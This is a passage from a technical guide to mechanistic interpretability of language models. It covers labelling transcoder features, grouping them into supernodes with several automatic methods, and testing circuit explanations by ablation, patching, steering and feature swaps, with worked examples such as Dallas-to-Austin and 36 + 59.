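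The three stronger models nearly always based their proposals on what they had observed, but they had more trouble testing them. GPT-5.4 designed the best experiments, but almost half of its code failed to run. Newer models would probably make fewer coding errors, though that wouldn't help with experiments that test the wrong thing. For an MLP that computed the length of the sequence, one agent proposed that it "applies a non-linear transformation to each token", which is true of almost any MLP. The agent then planned to switch off a few neurons, which couldn't have shown the proposal to be wrong.

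Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, a general coding agent, without HyVE's fixed procedure. It described the overall task correctly as often as HyVE did, but it ran experiments that changed the model's activity for only 15 of the tasks. For four of the others, it guessed from the example inputs and outputs without loading the model. A correct description is therefore weak evidence that the agent examined the mechanism.

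HyVE was also tried on ten components that Llama-3-8B, a naturally trained model, uses or seems to use when adding three numbers. Claude described eight correctly and GPT-5.4 six. Gemini, which had the best description score on the benchmark, described one correctly and got seven wrong. It often described a component as causing the answer because the component's output pointed towards that answer. Anyone who labels a feature only from the tokens it promotes can make the same mistake.

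### Writing a label for one prompt

A label can be right for most of a corpus and still be wrong for a particular prompt. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that adds "John" to the output for two unrelated facts, the name of the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. John doesn't appear in the neuron's automatic description, which is based on when the neuron activates. A list of the tokens the neuron promotes when its activation is positive would also be misleading, because its activation is negative in both cases, which reverses its effect. For these prompts, "adds 'John'" is a better label than the automatic one.

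Labelling a neuron for a single prompt can also be easier than labelling it for a whole corpus. In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less. A neuron with several roles across a corpus will therefore usually have just one on a given prompt, and the label only has to describe that one. The label should still mention that other roles exist, or a reader may apply it to prompts where it doesn't hold.

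The label also has to be specific enough that a test could show it to be wrong. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) warns its judge model against descriptions such as "things", "terms" and "important words", and against long lists joined by commas. A long list can fit almost any set of examples, and a label as broad as "geography" would fit nearly every feature in the Dallas graph.

A good label for the Texas feature might read: "Active at 'is' when the city in the question is in Texas, even if the prompt doesn't name the state. Tested only on questions about state capitals." If the label is right, the feature will stay active when "Houston" replaces "Dallas" and become inactive when "Oakland" does. If the feature is inactive for Houston, it probably represents Dallas rather than Texas. If it is active for Oakland, it may represent American states in general. Rewording the question as "Dallas is in a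 state whose capital is" would show whether the feature depends on the original phrasing.

The right word substitutions for testing a label depend on what the label describes. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* points out that a feature for a grammatical contrast should keep tracking that contrast when the words change, but a feature for a particular word may stop activating when that word is removed.

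These checks require only running the model on a few more prompts. They test when the feature is active, so they can support the label "Texas" but can't show that the feature helped produce "Austin".

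## Grouping components into larger units

An attribution graph can be hard to follow even when every label is right, because many of its nodes play almost the same role. Researchers merge such nodes into groups, called supernodes, and redraw the graph with one box per group. In a simplified diagram of the Dallas prompt, the boxes marked "Texas" and "say Austin" are supernodes.

### Why nodes share a role

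A node stands for one feature at one position, so a feature active on four tokens produces four nodes. Large transcoders add more near-duplicates through feature splitting, and per-layer transcoders add more by repeating features across layers.

Whether two features play the same role depends on the prompt. In "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", three features are active on "Digital", and each responds to the word in different cases and contexts. Ameisen and colleagues treat them as one unit because only the word's initial "D" matters here, and all three have positive edges to the same later nodes. In a prompt comparing digital cameras and digital currencies, the same three features might belong in separate groups.

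They grouped nodes by hand. Depending on the claim they were making, they grouped features that are active in similar contexts, promote similar tokens, or have similar incoming or outgoing edges. They generally wanted the nodes in a group to promote one another and to push later nodes in the same direction. They also tried clustering features automatically by their decoder vectors or their edges, but no automatic method produced all the groups they needed.

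With this flexibility, a researcher who expects to find a Texas step can probably find some features to put in a "Texas" box. Ameisen and colleagues did not measure how coherent their groups were and left readers to judge. They also acknowledge that grouping by hand is slow and probably loses information.

### Edges between supernodes

An edge between two features is a direct linear contribution, so the simplest edge between a source group S and a target group T is the sum of all the edges from members of S to members of T:

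E(S→T) = Σ A(s→t), over every s in S and every t in T

Suppose a Dallas group and a Texas group have two features each (the numbers are invented). One Dallas feature contributes 1.5 and 1.0 to the two Texas features, and the other contributes 0.5 and −0.8. The edge between the groups is the sum, 1.5 + 1.0 + 0.5 − 0.8 = 2.2. The diagram shows a single positive arrow, although one Dallas feature suppresses one Texas feature. Requiring the members of a group to have effects with the same sign prevents this.

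If the target group has one feature, the sum is exactly what the source group adds to that feature's input. If it has several, the sum can be misleading because features activate on different scales, and the one with the largest numbers dominates. One remedy is to convert each target feature's inputs into shares before adding them, as in pruning.

Merging nodes also hides the edges within each group and can create loops, even though the original graph has none. For example, Copenhagen and Denmark features alternate in the per-layer graph for "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". Grouping them into two boxes would create arrows in both directions between the boxes, and a reader could no longer tell which features came first.

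### Grouping by causes and effects

*ADAG*, released in April 2026, describes a fully automatic pipeline that groups neurons by what activates them and how they affect the output. The usual evidence for labels can miss causes and effects elsewhere in the text. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the eight preceding tokens accounted well for a neuron's activation only in the first three layers.

The pipeline therefore gives each neuron an attribution profile on each prompt, made up of two lists of numbers:

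input profile: xᵢ · ∂m/∂xᵢ, for each input token *i*

output profile: m · ∂zⱼ/∂m, for each candidate output token *j*

Here m is the neuron's activation, xᵢ is the vector for input token i, and zⱼ is the logit of candidate output j. The input profile divides the neuron's activation among the words of the prompt, and the output profile gives the neuron's contribution to each of the five highest logits. Both use the RelP rules, so they include effects that pass through other neurons.

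To compare two neurons, the researchers calculate the cosine similarity of their input profiles and of their output profiles, and set negative values to zero. They then combine the two results, p and q, with a harmonic mean:

similarity = 2pq / (p + q)

If p is 0.9 and q is 0.1, the harmonic mean is 0.18 and the ordinary mean is 0.5. Two neurons that both respond to "Dallas" but push the output in opposite directions get a similarity of zero. The researchers average the similarities over all the prompts whose circuits contain both neurons and collect the results in a table S.

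Next, they apply spectral clustering, which looks for groups with strong links inside them and weak links between them. It starts from the matrix

L = I − D^(−1/2) S D^(−1/2)

where I is the identity matrix and D holds each neuron's total similarity to all the neurons. The eigenvectors of L with the *k* smallest eigenvalues give each neuron a position in a *k*-dimensional space, and a standard algorithm, k-means, sorts nearby neurons into *k* groups. The researchers choose *k* by hand. For a set of questions about state capitals, they used 64.

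They compared several versions of the clustering on these questions, with these results for 64 groups:

| Method | Variation in group size | Silhouette score | Opposing pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonic mean, normalised by D | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.0% |
| Ordinary mean, normalised by D | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.5% |
| Harmonic mean, not normalised | 3.05 | 0.20 | 11.7% |
| Ordinary mean, not normalised | 2.04 | 0.27 | 5.2% |
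| K-means on the profiles themselves | 4.16 | 0.02 | 10.3% |

Variation in group size is the standard deviation divided by the mean, so a high value suggests that a few huge groups hold most of the neurons. The silhouette score runs from −1 to 1 and measures how much closer neurons are to their own group than to the nearest other one. Opposing pairs are neurons in the same group whose effects on the candidate outputs all have opposite signs. (For the ordinary mean, the table shows the version that sets negative averages to zero.)

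The chosen method avoids lopsided groups and opposing pairs, but most of that improvement comes from the normalisation, not the harmonic mean. The method's silhouette score is only 0.19, so many neurons are nearly as close to another group as to their own.

To describe a group, the pipeline averages its members' profiles. One language model then describes the inputs and another describes the outputs. Simulation scores measure how well each description predicts the profile. The researchers tested this on eight groups that people had assembled for the Dallas question. For inputs, a human expert's descriptions scored 0.779 on average and the automatic ones scored 0.774. For outputs, the expert's scored 0.648 and the automatic ones scored 0.812.

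These scores overstate how well the automatic method performs, because the researchers kept the highest-scoring of 20 automatic descriptions for each group. Even so, the automatic input description for "say Austin" scored only 0.437, compared with 0.665 for the expert's.

The researchers then ran the whole pipeline on the capitals questions and removed one group at a time from the Dallas circuit. Llama normally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5 percent. Without the group labelled "capital city first token", it answered "Texas" with a probability of 93.4 percent. Removing the "Dallas Texas" group had the second-largest effect, the drop to 52.7 percent mentioned earlier. Removing any of the other 23 groups left "Austin" at 87.9 percent or higher. Some of these groups have labels such as "Hawaii Hilo" and "Iowa Cedar Rapids" because the pipeline forms its groups from all the questions together.

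A bigger problem is that the "Dallas Texas" group combines the city and the state, so the diagram can't show Dallas features activating Texas features, as the two-step explanation requires. The profiles of Dallas and Texas neurons are probably too similar to separate, because on this prompt both kinds of neuron trace back to the word "Dallas" and both make "Austin" more likely. Replacing "Dallas" with "Houston", as when testing a label, would help to separate them.

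In Qwen3 32B, a larger model, the groups had stronger effects. Removing "Austin Dallas capital" cut the probability of "Austin" from nearly 100 percent to 2.6 percent, and removing "Sacramento S-capitals" cut it to 1.0 percent. The researchers describe the second group as a broad capitals group, so its automatic label would badly mislead anyone reading the Dallas diagram.

The pipeline also found groups of neurons that influenced how often Llama gave harmful medical advice.

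### Having a language model sort the descriptions

Patel and colleagues tried a much simpler method, asking GPT-5 mini to sort the features into groups. The model had already written a description of each feature, and they also gave it the prompt and the three most likely next tokens.

The model first proposes and names groups for the 50 most influential features. It then goes through the rest in batches of 50, assigning each feature to an existing group, occasionally starting a new one, or leaving the feature ungrouped. In a final pass, it merges equivalent groups, drops irrelevant ones and moves misplaced features. The model is instructed to keep "say Texas" separate from "Texas", to separate both from features that suppress Texas, and to leave out most grammatical features.

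The researchers compared the results with human groupings of 15 graphs for Gemma-2-2B. In the feature test, a judge model read a group's description and had to pick the one feature out of ten that belonged to the group. In the text test, it had to pick the five texts out of ten that activated the group's features.

| Grouping | Features grouped per graph | Feature test | Text test |
|---|---|---|---|
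| Human | 33.7 | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| Automatic, top 50 features | 26.9 | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| Automatic, all features | 207.5 | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random | – | 22.1% | 54.7% |

The two methods nearly tie on the text test, which is good enough for an automatic method that takes so little effort. Its lead on the feature test is less impressive. That test uses feature descriptions, which the model also used to form the groups, whereas people may have grouped features for reasons the descriptions don't mention. The test also draws its wrong options from the ungrouped features. Once the model has grouped every relevant feature, only irrelevant ones remain as wrong options, which may explain much of the rise to 93.4 percent.

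The pipeline's main test was 100 questions about capitals, half about US states and half about countries. It found the intermediate step in 97 of them. In two of the three failures, it missed relevant features that were in the graph, and in the third, the pruned graph had no such features. This is strong evidence that the method can find an intermediate step when one exists. However, the pipeline instructs the model to keep intermediate reasoning steps, so it might do worse at finding a mechanism that nobody had anticipated.

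Patel and colleagues also changed the activity of the intermediate groups, using constrained patching to limit side effects. As expected, setting a group to zero generally lowered the probability of the correct answer, and doubling it generally raised that probability, whether or not the model had originally answered correctly. They did not repeat the test with random groups of the same size, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from disrupting the model in general.

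Sorting a heavily pruned graph of 40 to 80 features costs about 5 cents, and a graph of about 585 features about 60 cents, so researchers can afford to search for interesting graphs. Patel and colleagues annotated 1,000 graphs for sentences from Wikipedia and had another model select ten, two of which they judged interesting. In one, Gemma continued "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". Features for rivers were active although the text hadn't mentioned water, and when Gemma kept writing, it named a river.

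The method failed on addition. Of the 1,885 groups it produced across about 200 sums, only 12 had names that referred to a step in the calculation. Most were named after a digit or symbol in the prompt, or a number the model might output. Yet on a sample of 20 of these graphs, the groups scored 87 percent on the feature test and 70 percent on the text test. A group called "digit 4" can be coherent without explaining how the model adds.

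Grouping was also harder with neurons. On the capitals questions, the pipeline placed 60 percent of transcoder features in groups but only 22 percent of neurons. Part of this gap comes from the size of the graphs, since the neuron graphs averaged about 148 nodes and the transcoder graphs about 45. But for the question about Burlington, the pipeline found a group for Vermont only with transcoder features.

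### Grouping by responses to related prompts

Birardi and Paulo group features by how they behave on a few new prompts written for the purpose, a method they call probe prompting. They introduced it in November 2025 and substantially revised the paper in 2026, and the results here are from the revised version.

A language model picks out the main concepts in the original prompt and writes four or five related sentences. For the Dallas prompt, these include "The capital city of Texas is Austin" and "A state in the United States is Texas". The researchers run every feature on each sentence and record where it is most active and how concentrated its activity is. Fixed rules then assign the feature to one of four roles. The rules apply in this order, and the first match decides:

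| Role | Main condition |
|---|---|
| Detector for one word | Peaks on the same word in at least 80% of the sentences |
| "Say X" | In layer 7 or later, peaks reliably on function words such as "is" or "the" |
| Relationship | Activity is spread over much of the sentence |
| Concept | Usually peaks on content words, or is in layer 3 or earlier |

A "say X" feature takes its name from a nearby content word. For example, one feature in layer 20 is weakly active (3.6) on "is" in the Dallas prompt, which could mean it detects "is". But in one of the new sentences, its activation rises to about 63 on "the" in "the capital city", so the method names it "Say (capital)". Features with the same role and name form a supernode.

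Fixed rules let a reader trace every assignment to a particular threshold and dispute it. But the researchers tuned the thresholds by hand on a few pilot graphs, and the method depends on a list of English function words. The method failed on a French prompt until they added French function words to the list.

On the Dallas prompt, the method sorts 458 features into eight groups: "capital", "state", "Texas", "Dallas", "Austin", "Say (capital)", "Say (Texas)" and "Say (Austin)". Its completeness and replacement scores are higher than those of the human version, but they don't measure whether the groups are right. Both scores depend only on which features are in some group, so shuffling the 458 features among the eight groups would not change them.

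The names can also be too specific. When Birardi and Paulo compared the Dallas graph with one for Oakland, 15 features had moved from "Say (Austin)" to "Say (Sacramento)". A feature active in both cases probably favours capitals in general, or does something broader. The name "Say (Austin)" describes the feature's role on one prompt, but a reader could easily think the feature is specific to Austin.

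### Swapping one state for another

Birardi and Paulo's more informative test checks whether altering the groups changes the answer in a specific way. For example, while the model answers a question about Fort Wayne, they swap Indiana for Minnesota by suppressing the groups for Indiana and its capital and amplifying the corresponding groups from a Minnesota graph. If the groups are right, the model should name Saint Paul instead of Indianapolis. A swap succeeds if the new answer, or a recognisable part of it, appears in the model's continuation.

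Human grouping was available only for Dallas, so the comparison between automatic and human groups used Texas as the target and each of the other 49 states as the source. The automatic groups succeeded for 40 states and the human groups for 38, so they performed about equally well. Using the 100 most influential features in the Dallas graph, ungrouped, worked for 6 states. Keeping the human-selected features but shuffling their group labels worked for none.

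The human groups amplified an average of four features per attempt, compared with about 97 for the automatic groups. For a reader, four features that redirect the answer are a much better explanation than 97. The test isn't fully independent, though, since the automatic groups supplied the features to suppress in both cases.

The researchers then tried all 2,450 swaps between two states, along with three other kinds of question:

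| Question | Default settings | Best settings for each swap | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 31.4% | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Authors of books | 6.7% | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Company founders | 23.5% | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| Painters' first names | 4.4% | 18.9% | 1.1% |

The headline success rate of 72.8 percent counts only the best result for each swap. The researchers tried seven combinations of groups, such as the state and capital without the city, and searched for a strength that worked when the default failed. At the default strength, the success rate was 31.4 percent with all the groups and 43.6 percent with the best single combination, state and capital. The 43.6 percent rate is a fairer estimate of what a researcher could expect without tuning each swap.

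The random features matched the chosen ones in number and layer. Both results were the best of several attempts, with three random sets and seven combinations of chosen features, but this difference is much too small to explain the gap between 72.8 and 0.7 percent. Features chosen by influence alone, with the same total influence as the labelled groups, succeeded in only 4.2 percent of swaps between states. The groups therefore contain information that influence doesn't provide.

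Removing the old answer was easy. At the default settings, the labelled groups removed the original capital in 92.8 percent of the swaps, but random features did so in 83.4 percent. For the other three kinds of question, random features removed the original answer more often than the labelled groups did. So if suppressing a "Texas" group makes "Austin" disappear, that is weak evidence for the label. Making "Saint Paul" appear is much stronger evidence, because very few sets of features can do that.

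Some failures showed that the labels were too broad. In one swap from Vermont to Kansas, the model named Hutchinson, a city in Kansas, instead of Topeka, the state capital. The amplified group apparently represented cities in Kansas, not specifically the capital.

### The three methods on the Dallas prompt

All three methods find groups related to Texas and to capitals, but they use different evidence:

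| | *ADAG* | Patel and colleagues | Birardi and Paulo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units | Neurons in Llama 3.1 8B | Per-layer transcoder features in Gemma-2-2B | Cross-layer transcoder features in Gemma-2-2B |
| Evidence for grouping | Input words that activate a neuron and answers it affects | Written descriptions, the prompt and likely answers | Where features peak in related sentences |
| Not used for grouping | Layer and links between neurons | Layer, position and links between features | Links between features and measured effects on the answer |
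| Main scores | How well descriptions predict the profiles | How well descriptions identify members | Coverage of the graph and success of swaps |

None of the three methods uses the direct links between components to form groups, although the finished diagram is supposed to show those links. This matters most for the step from Dallas to Texas. *ADAG* groups neurons by where their activity comes from and where it leads, so it merges the city with the state. The other two methods keep them apart because Dallas and Texas features have different descriptions and are most active on different words. But separate "Dallas" and "Texas" boxes don't show that one activates the other, a claim that depends on the edge between them.

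The scores also don't show which method is best, because they come from different models and units and measure different things. Running all three methods on the same graph with the same swap test would be a much better comparison, but nobody has done that yet.

Having a language model sort the features is a sensible first step for a single prompt like this one, because it takes little work and its groups are easy to read. Probe prompting is a good second step when the exact role of a group matters. Attribution profiles are most useful when features have similar descriptions but may push the answer in opposite directions.

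### A coherent group need not be a causal unit

Features with related meanings don't always work together in the model. Suppose a "Texas" group has two features, one adding 3 to the logit of "Austin" and the other subtracting 3. A judge would find the group coherent, but removing both features would leave the logit unchanged. A researcher might then conclude that Texas played no part in the answer, even though the two features had strong effects that cancelled out.

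A group can also represent something real without being necessary for the model's answer. For the sum 18 + 24, *ADAG* found groups for even sums and for sums near 42, which match the rules of thumb that earlier work had found in language models. Neither removing nor doubling any single group changed the model's top answer, probably because the model combines several of these rules.

A feature may also seem unrelated to the rest of its group but help to produce the same output. Ameisen and colleagues' Michael Jordan group includes a feature that responds more strongly to "synergy" than to his name. An automatic coherence test would probably mark its inclusion as a mistake, although the feature may help to produce "basketball" on the prompt being explained.

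A simple check is to split a group in half at random and change each half separately. If changing either half of a "Texas" group pushes the model from "Austin" towards other capitals, treating the group as one unit is reasonable. If only one half has an effect, the researcher should shrink the group, and if the halves have opposite effects, the researcher should split it into two units.

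## Testing the explanation by changing the model's internal activity

A labelled and grouped graph implies predictions about what would happen if part of the model behaved differently. If the Texas features helped to produce "Austin", suppressing them should make "Austin" less likely, and replacing them with California features should make "Sacramento" more likely. Researchers test these predictions with interventions, which means changing an internal activation while the model runs and observing the effects.

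The test has to be run on the original model. The graph describes the local replacement model, so an intervention on the replacement model would agree with the graph by definition, as *DifFRACT* notes. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) compares the replacement model to a model organism in biology, such as a mouse standing in for a human patient. In the Dallas experiment, the features belong to the transcoder, but the researchers measured the effect in Haiku itself.

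### The procedure

1. Write down the prediction. It should name the downstream features and the answer that will change, the direction of each change, and something that will stay the same.
2. Choose the features or neurons to change, and the token positions at which to change them.
3. Choose the kind of change, such as removing the features or replacing them with others.
4. Choose the strength of the change and the layers in which to apply it.
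5. Run the original model with the change and without it.
6. Compare the downstream features and the answer with the prediction, including whatever should have stayed the same.

A researcher who has already seen the result of an intervention can usually find a label that fits it. Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and groups before measuring the effects of interventions, which removes the easiest way to adjust the explanation afterwards. But they did not formally preregister their hypotheses, so readers have to take their word for what they expected.

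The comparison in step 5 also needs the right baseline, because some methods replace the model's activity with a reconstruction made from features, and the reconstruction alone can change the answer. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) therefore includes a run that converts the activity into features and back without editing the features. The effect of the edit is the difference between the edited run and this one.

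### Ablation, patching, steering and swaps

Suppose a Texas feature has an activation of 2 on the Dallas prompt and 0 when Oakland replaces Dallas (the numbers are invented). Ablation removes the feature's contribution, usually by setting its activation to 0 or to its average over many prompts. This tests whether the model relied on the feature, given everything else that was active.

Activation patching copies activity from one prompt into another. The researcher saves part of the model's internal activity on the Oakland prompt and inserts it at the same place while the model processes the Dallas prompt. The Texas feature is 0 on the Oakland prompt, so patching only that feature would be the same as ablating it. Patching the whole residual stream at "is" would also copy in the California feature and everything else that differs between the prompts. If the answer then changes, the information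 was at that position and layer, but the test doesn't show which feature carried it.

Steering scales an activation or adds a fixed amount to it. Multiplying an activation *a* by a factor M changes what the feature writes by

(M − 1) × a × decoder vector

Ablation sets M = 0. Negative steering with M = −1 sets the Texas feature to −2, so it changes the residual stream twice as much as ablation does. It also gives the feature a value it could never have naturally, since transcoder features are never negative.

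In a feature swap, the researcher suppresses one group of features and activates another. Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with California features taken from the Oakland prompt. Similar swaps worked for places that are not US states, but the researchers had to activate the new features more strongly. They suggest that these features fit less naturally into a mechanism that was handling states.

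A swap is usually the most demanding of these tests because it requires predicting a specific new answer. It can also test where a mechanism operates. When Haiku writes a rhyming couplet, features for possible final words are already active at the end of the first line. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the features for "rabbit" and "habit" and activated one for "green" at each token position in turn. The change affected the final word only when made at the line break, which is where the planning appeared in the graph. In a random sample of 25 poems, Haiku ended its line with the inserted word in 70 percent of cases. This is more convincing than a single example because the researchers didn't choose the poems for their results.

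### Choosing the layers

A cross-layer feature writes to many layers. Ameisen and colleagues warn that adding its vector at every one of them as the model runs can count the feature's effect twice. Suppose a feature writes 1 unit to layer 2 and 1 unit to layer 3, and in the original model the unit at layer 3 is a response to the one at layer 2. If a researcher adds 1 unit at layer 2, layer 3 will produce its own unit in response. Adding the feature's second unit there makes 2 units at layer 3, although the feature represents only 1. Over many layers, the excess can become large.

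Constrained patching avoids counting an intervention's effects twice. Researchers calculate all the altered MLP outputs once, before the run, hold the MLPs at those values up to a chosen layer, and let the model run normally from there. Because the outputs in the altered range are fixed, the intervention can't change them further during the run.

The drawback is that the result depends on where the range of layers ends. If it ends early, the feature's writes to later layers stay unchanged, and the test misses part of its effect. If it covers every layer, no MLP can respond to the change, so the test doesn't show how the model would behave. The graph can help in choosing where to end the range. In the acronym example, the "Analytics" features act mostly through groups in layer 13 and later, such as "say DA_". Ending the range before layer 13 lets those groups respond, while a longer range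 holds some of them fixed and hides part of the effect.

Iterative patching recalculates the features within the range after each change, so it includes the knock-on effects that constrained patching blocks. But each recalculation converts activity into features and back, which introduces errors that can build up. Ameisen and colleagues prefer constrained patching for checking edges because it is more precise. Hanna and colleagues' circuit-tracer library uses iterative patching by default, but also offers constrained patching and a version limited to direct effects. Two researchers who suppress the same feature by the same amount can therefore get different results if they use different settings.

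### Which results are informative

Suppose the graph shows feature A exciting B, B exciting C, and C raising the logit of the answer. If a researcher suppresses A and B weakens, this does little to confirm the graph, because the set-up nearly guarantees it. With attention frozen, A's effect on B is a fixed linear amount, which the researcher already used to calculate the edge from A to B. If the range of altered layers ends at B's layer, B is certain to weaken. The effects on C and the answer are more informative because they depend on how the original model responds to the change in B.

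The Dallas experiments produced both kinds of result. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but hardly affected "say a capital". The drop in "Texas" was nearly guaranteed. The changes in Haiku's output are more informative. Haiku named other state capitals when the researchers suppressed "Dallas", and it stopped naming capitals when they suppressed "say a capital". Lindsey and colleagues regard effects on the model's actual output as the most important evidence, partly because these artefacts of the method don't affect them.

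Suppressing the "Dallas" features changes the answer, but this doesn't show that the model used Texas as an intermediate step, because the direct route from Dallas to Austin also starts at those features. Replacing the "Texas" features with "California" features is a better test of that step because it leaves the "Dallas" features unchanged.

Components that change little can also be informative. On the Michael Jordan prompt, suppressing either the "sport" group or the Jordan group had a large effect on the logit of "basketball" and a smaller effect on the other group, which suggests that the two paths run in parallel. If the Jordan features had worked mainly by activating the "sport" features, suppressing the Jordan group should have had a large effect on the "sport" group too.

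### Working through 36 + 59

For the sum 36 + 59, the graph for Haiku has one path that works out the last digit and others that estimate the size of the answer. On the last-digit path, features for "_6" and "_9" (numbers ending in 6 and 9) activate a "_6 + _9" feature, which activates features for sums ending in 5. Another path leads to features for sums near 92, and together the paths produce 95.

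Ameisen and colleagues steered each group of features to the negative of its normal value. Suppressing "_6" weakened the whole last-digit path but left the features for sums near 92 mostly intact. Suppressing the features for the rough size of either number weakened the near-92 features, while the last-digit path stayed mostly intact. This is good evidence that the two paths are separate, since each change mainly affected the path it should have.

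The new answers are harder to interpret. With "_6" suppressed, Haiku confidently answered 98. The tens digit was still 9, and the 8 matches the last digit of 9 + 9 = 18. The model may have used the remaining digit twice, but this is speculative.

If that reading is right, suppressing "_9" should make the model add 6 to itself and answer 92, since 6 + 6 = 12. Haiku answered 91. The tens digit was again unchanged, which supports the claim about separate paths, but the last digit did not match the prediction. Ameisen and colleagues advise treating such numerology with skepticism. A researcher who had tried only the first experiment would have had a simple but probably false explanation of what the model does with a missing digit.

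The graph shows what "_6" contributes but not what the model would do without it, so it doesn't predict which digit would replace the 5. Suppressing the "_6 + _9" feature spread the model's predictions over a range of about 5 instead of producing a single new answer. Suppressing the feature for sums ending in 95 spread them more widely.

Replacing one addition feature with another lets researchers predict which digit should appear. The "_6 + _9" feature is also active in some academic citations, where Haiku seems to work out a journal's publication year by adding the volume number to the year before the journal began. For volume 36 of *Polymer*, it predicts 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced "_6 + _9" with "_9 + _9", the prediction became 1998, which ends in 8 as 9 + 9 does. The direct effect on the output was weak, so most of the effect passed through the features for sums. This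 result is better evidence than the earlier 98 because the expected digit was known in advance.

### How well graphs predict interventions in general

Case studies can't show how often a graph is wrong. For a broader check, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and measured how much each downstream feature changed, relative to its original activation. They then compared these changes with the graph's influence values for the same pairs of features. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 means that both measures rank the pairs identically and 0 means that the rankings are unrelated. In the scatter plots they show, few pairs had a large influence but no effect, or a large effect but no influence.

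This makes graph influence a fairly good guide to which features are worth testing. It does not mean that a given edge has a 72 percent chance of being right. The changes covered the ablated feature's own layer and the next two, so some pairs were probably direct connections whose effects the set-up nearly guarantees. The comparison also ignored signs, so it couldn't reveal an edge that was positive in the graph but negative in the model.

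They also made the same change in the local replacement model and in the original model, then compared how each model's activity shifted. One layer later, the shifts already differed somewhat. Their cosine similarity was about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular, and the normalized squared error was about 0.4. Both measures became much worse over later layers.

The shifts diverged more in size than in direction, especially with larger sets of features. The researchers suspect this is because the replacement model doesn't update the numbers it divides by when normalising the residual stream. Per-layer transcoders gave broadly similar results.

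An explanation is therefore more trustworthy over short distances. If a graph links a feature in layer 3 directly to one in layer 5, we can reasonably predict the sign and rough size of the effect. An explanation that runs from layer 3 to the output should be tested at several points along the way. Ameisen and colleagues accept that their descriptions may be only coarsely accurate. They usually changed whole groups of features and checked the direction of the effects, whereas a fully faithful graph would predict the effect of changing any one feature at any layer.

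### Features that look alike but act differently

The result can depend on which feature researchers change. In a May 2026 update, Anthropic researchers asked a model for the colour of grass and found two features that both seemed to represent green. The features were active on the same word and in similar layers, promoted similar tokens, and had similar text examples. Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", but suppressing the other had no effect.

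The effective feature fed into features for naming colours, including one for saying "green", while the other fed into features for writing colours as hexadecimal codes. The researchers therefore asked the model for the hex value of green. This time, suppressing the second feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue, which showed that both features were causally important, but on different prompts.

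To see whether connections help more generally, they collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, suppressing one of the features changed the answer. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features by how likely this was to happen when each was suppressed. A score of 0 means it always ranked the right feature first, and random guessing would average 0.5.

| Information given about each feature | Average rank of the right feature |
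|---|---|
| Text examples | 0.457 |
| Text examples and promoted tokens | 0.446 |
| Text examples and downstream features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

With only the usual evidence for a label, the model did little better than guessing. Downstream features helped, but the best score was still poor, and ten groups is a small sample. A feature's label sounding right for the prompt is not a good enough reason to skip the intervention.

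The tokens a feature directly promotes can be even more misleading. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), researchers steered a model towards a concept and examined what led it to report detecting the change. When they ablated the 200 features that most strongly promoted "Yes", the detection rate hardly changed. Ablating fewer than 200 "gate" features cut the rate from 39.5 to 10.1 percent, even though those features directly lowered the logit of "Yes". A researcher who tested only the largest positive contributions would have missed the gate features.

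### Tuning the strength and layers

Almost any explanation might pass this test if a researcher keeps increasing the strength and trying other layers until the answer changes. This concern applies to published work. Ameisen and colleagues describe their choice of strengths as somewhat ad hoc, and for each group in the acronym study they chose the range of layers that reduced the logit most. Lindsey and colleagues had to set the synonym features to six times their normal activation to make Haiku give synonyms instead of antonyms.

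They defend using stronger changes on the grounds that the features capture a mechanism incompletely. If the Texas features carry only half of what the model represents about Texas, setting them to 0 leaves the other half in place, so a stronger change is needed to compensate. Constrained patching also cuts off some of a feature's effect, whichever range of layers the researcher chooses.

This is a plausible reason for needing more than ablation, but it could be used to justify almost any strength. The synonym experiment has some better support, because the answer changed at about four times the normal activation in English, French and Chinese, even though all the inserted features came from an English prompt. A threshold this consistent would be surprising if the researchers were merely disrupting the model.

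A researcher can reduce the problem by choosing the strength and layers of the change on some prompts and testing them on others, or by publishing the results for every setting tried. The researcher should run the same search for the random components used as a comparison, or the chosen features will have more chances to succeed.

### Frozen attention

Ameisen and colleagues keep attention patterns fixed during their interventions, as they do in the graph. If a feature affects the answer mainly by changing where the model attends, such a test would miss that effect. The antonym features in Haiku's circuit for finding the opposite of "small" seem to influence "large" in this way.

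Freezing attention is right for testing an edge, since the edge describes only what passes through fixed attention, but it misses any effect the feature has by changing attention. The simplest remedy is to run the intervention twice, once with attention frozen and once with it free to change. If suppressing the Texas features lowers the logit of "Austin" by 2 when attention is frozen and by 5 when it can change, the graph omits much of those features' effect, and the researcher should examine the attention heads before writing the explanation.

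### Compensation by other components

An ablation can also be misleading when other components appear to compensate for the disabled one, which is called self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that when researchers disabled one attention layer, another layer's effect increased. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found similar compensation on ordinary text when researchers disabled individual attention heads, but it was incomplete and noisy.

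Varying a component's signal by degrees can show whether another component acted as a backup or a counterweight in a given case. As the signal is reduced, a true backup's contribution should stay level until the signal is nearly gone and then rise, while a counterweight's should change in a straight line throughout. Ahmad and colleagues fitted lines to the contributions at three signal strengths and used them to predict the contributions at two others, with a median error of 9 percent of each unit's range. This favours the counterweight explanation, at least for true-or-false statements.

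Their work also shows that "ablation" is not one fixed amount of change. They compare a component's activation on two matched prompts, and define the strength of setting it to a value v as

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

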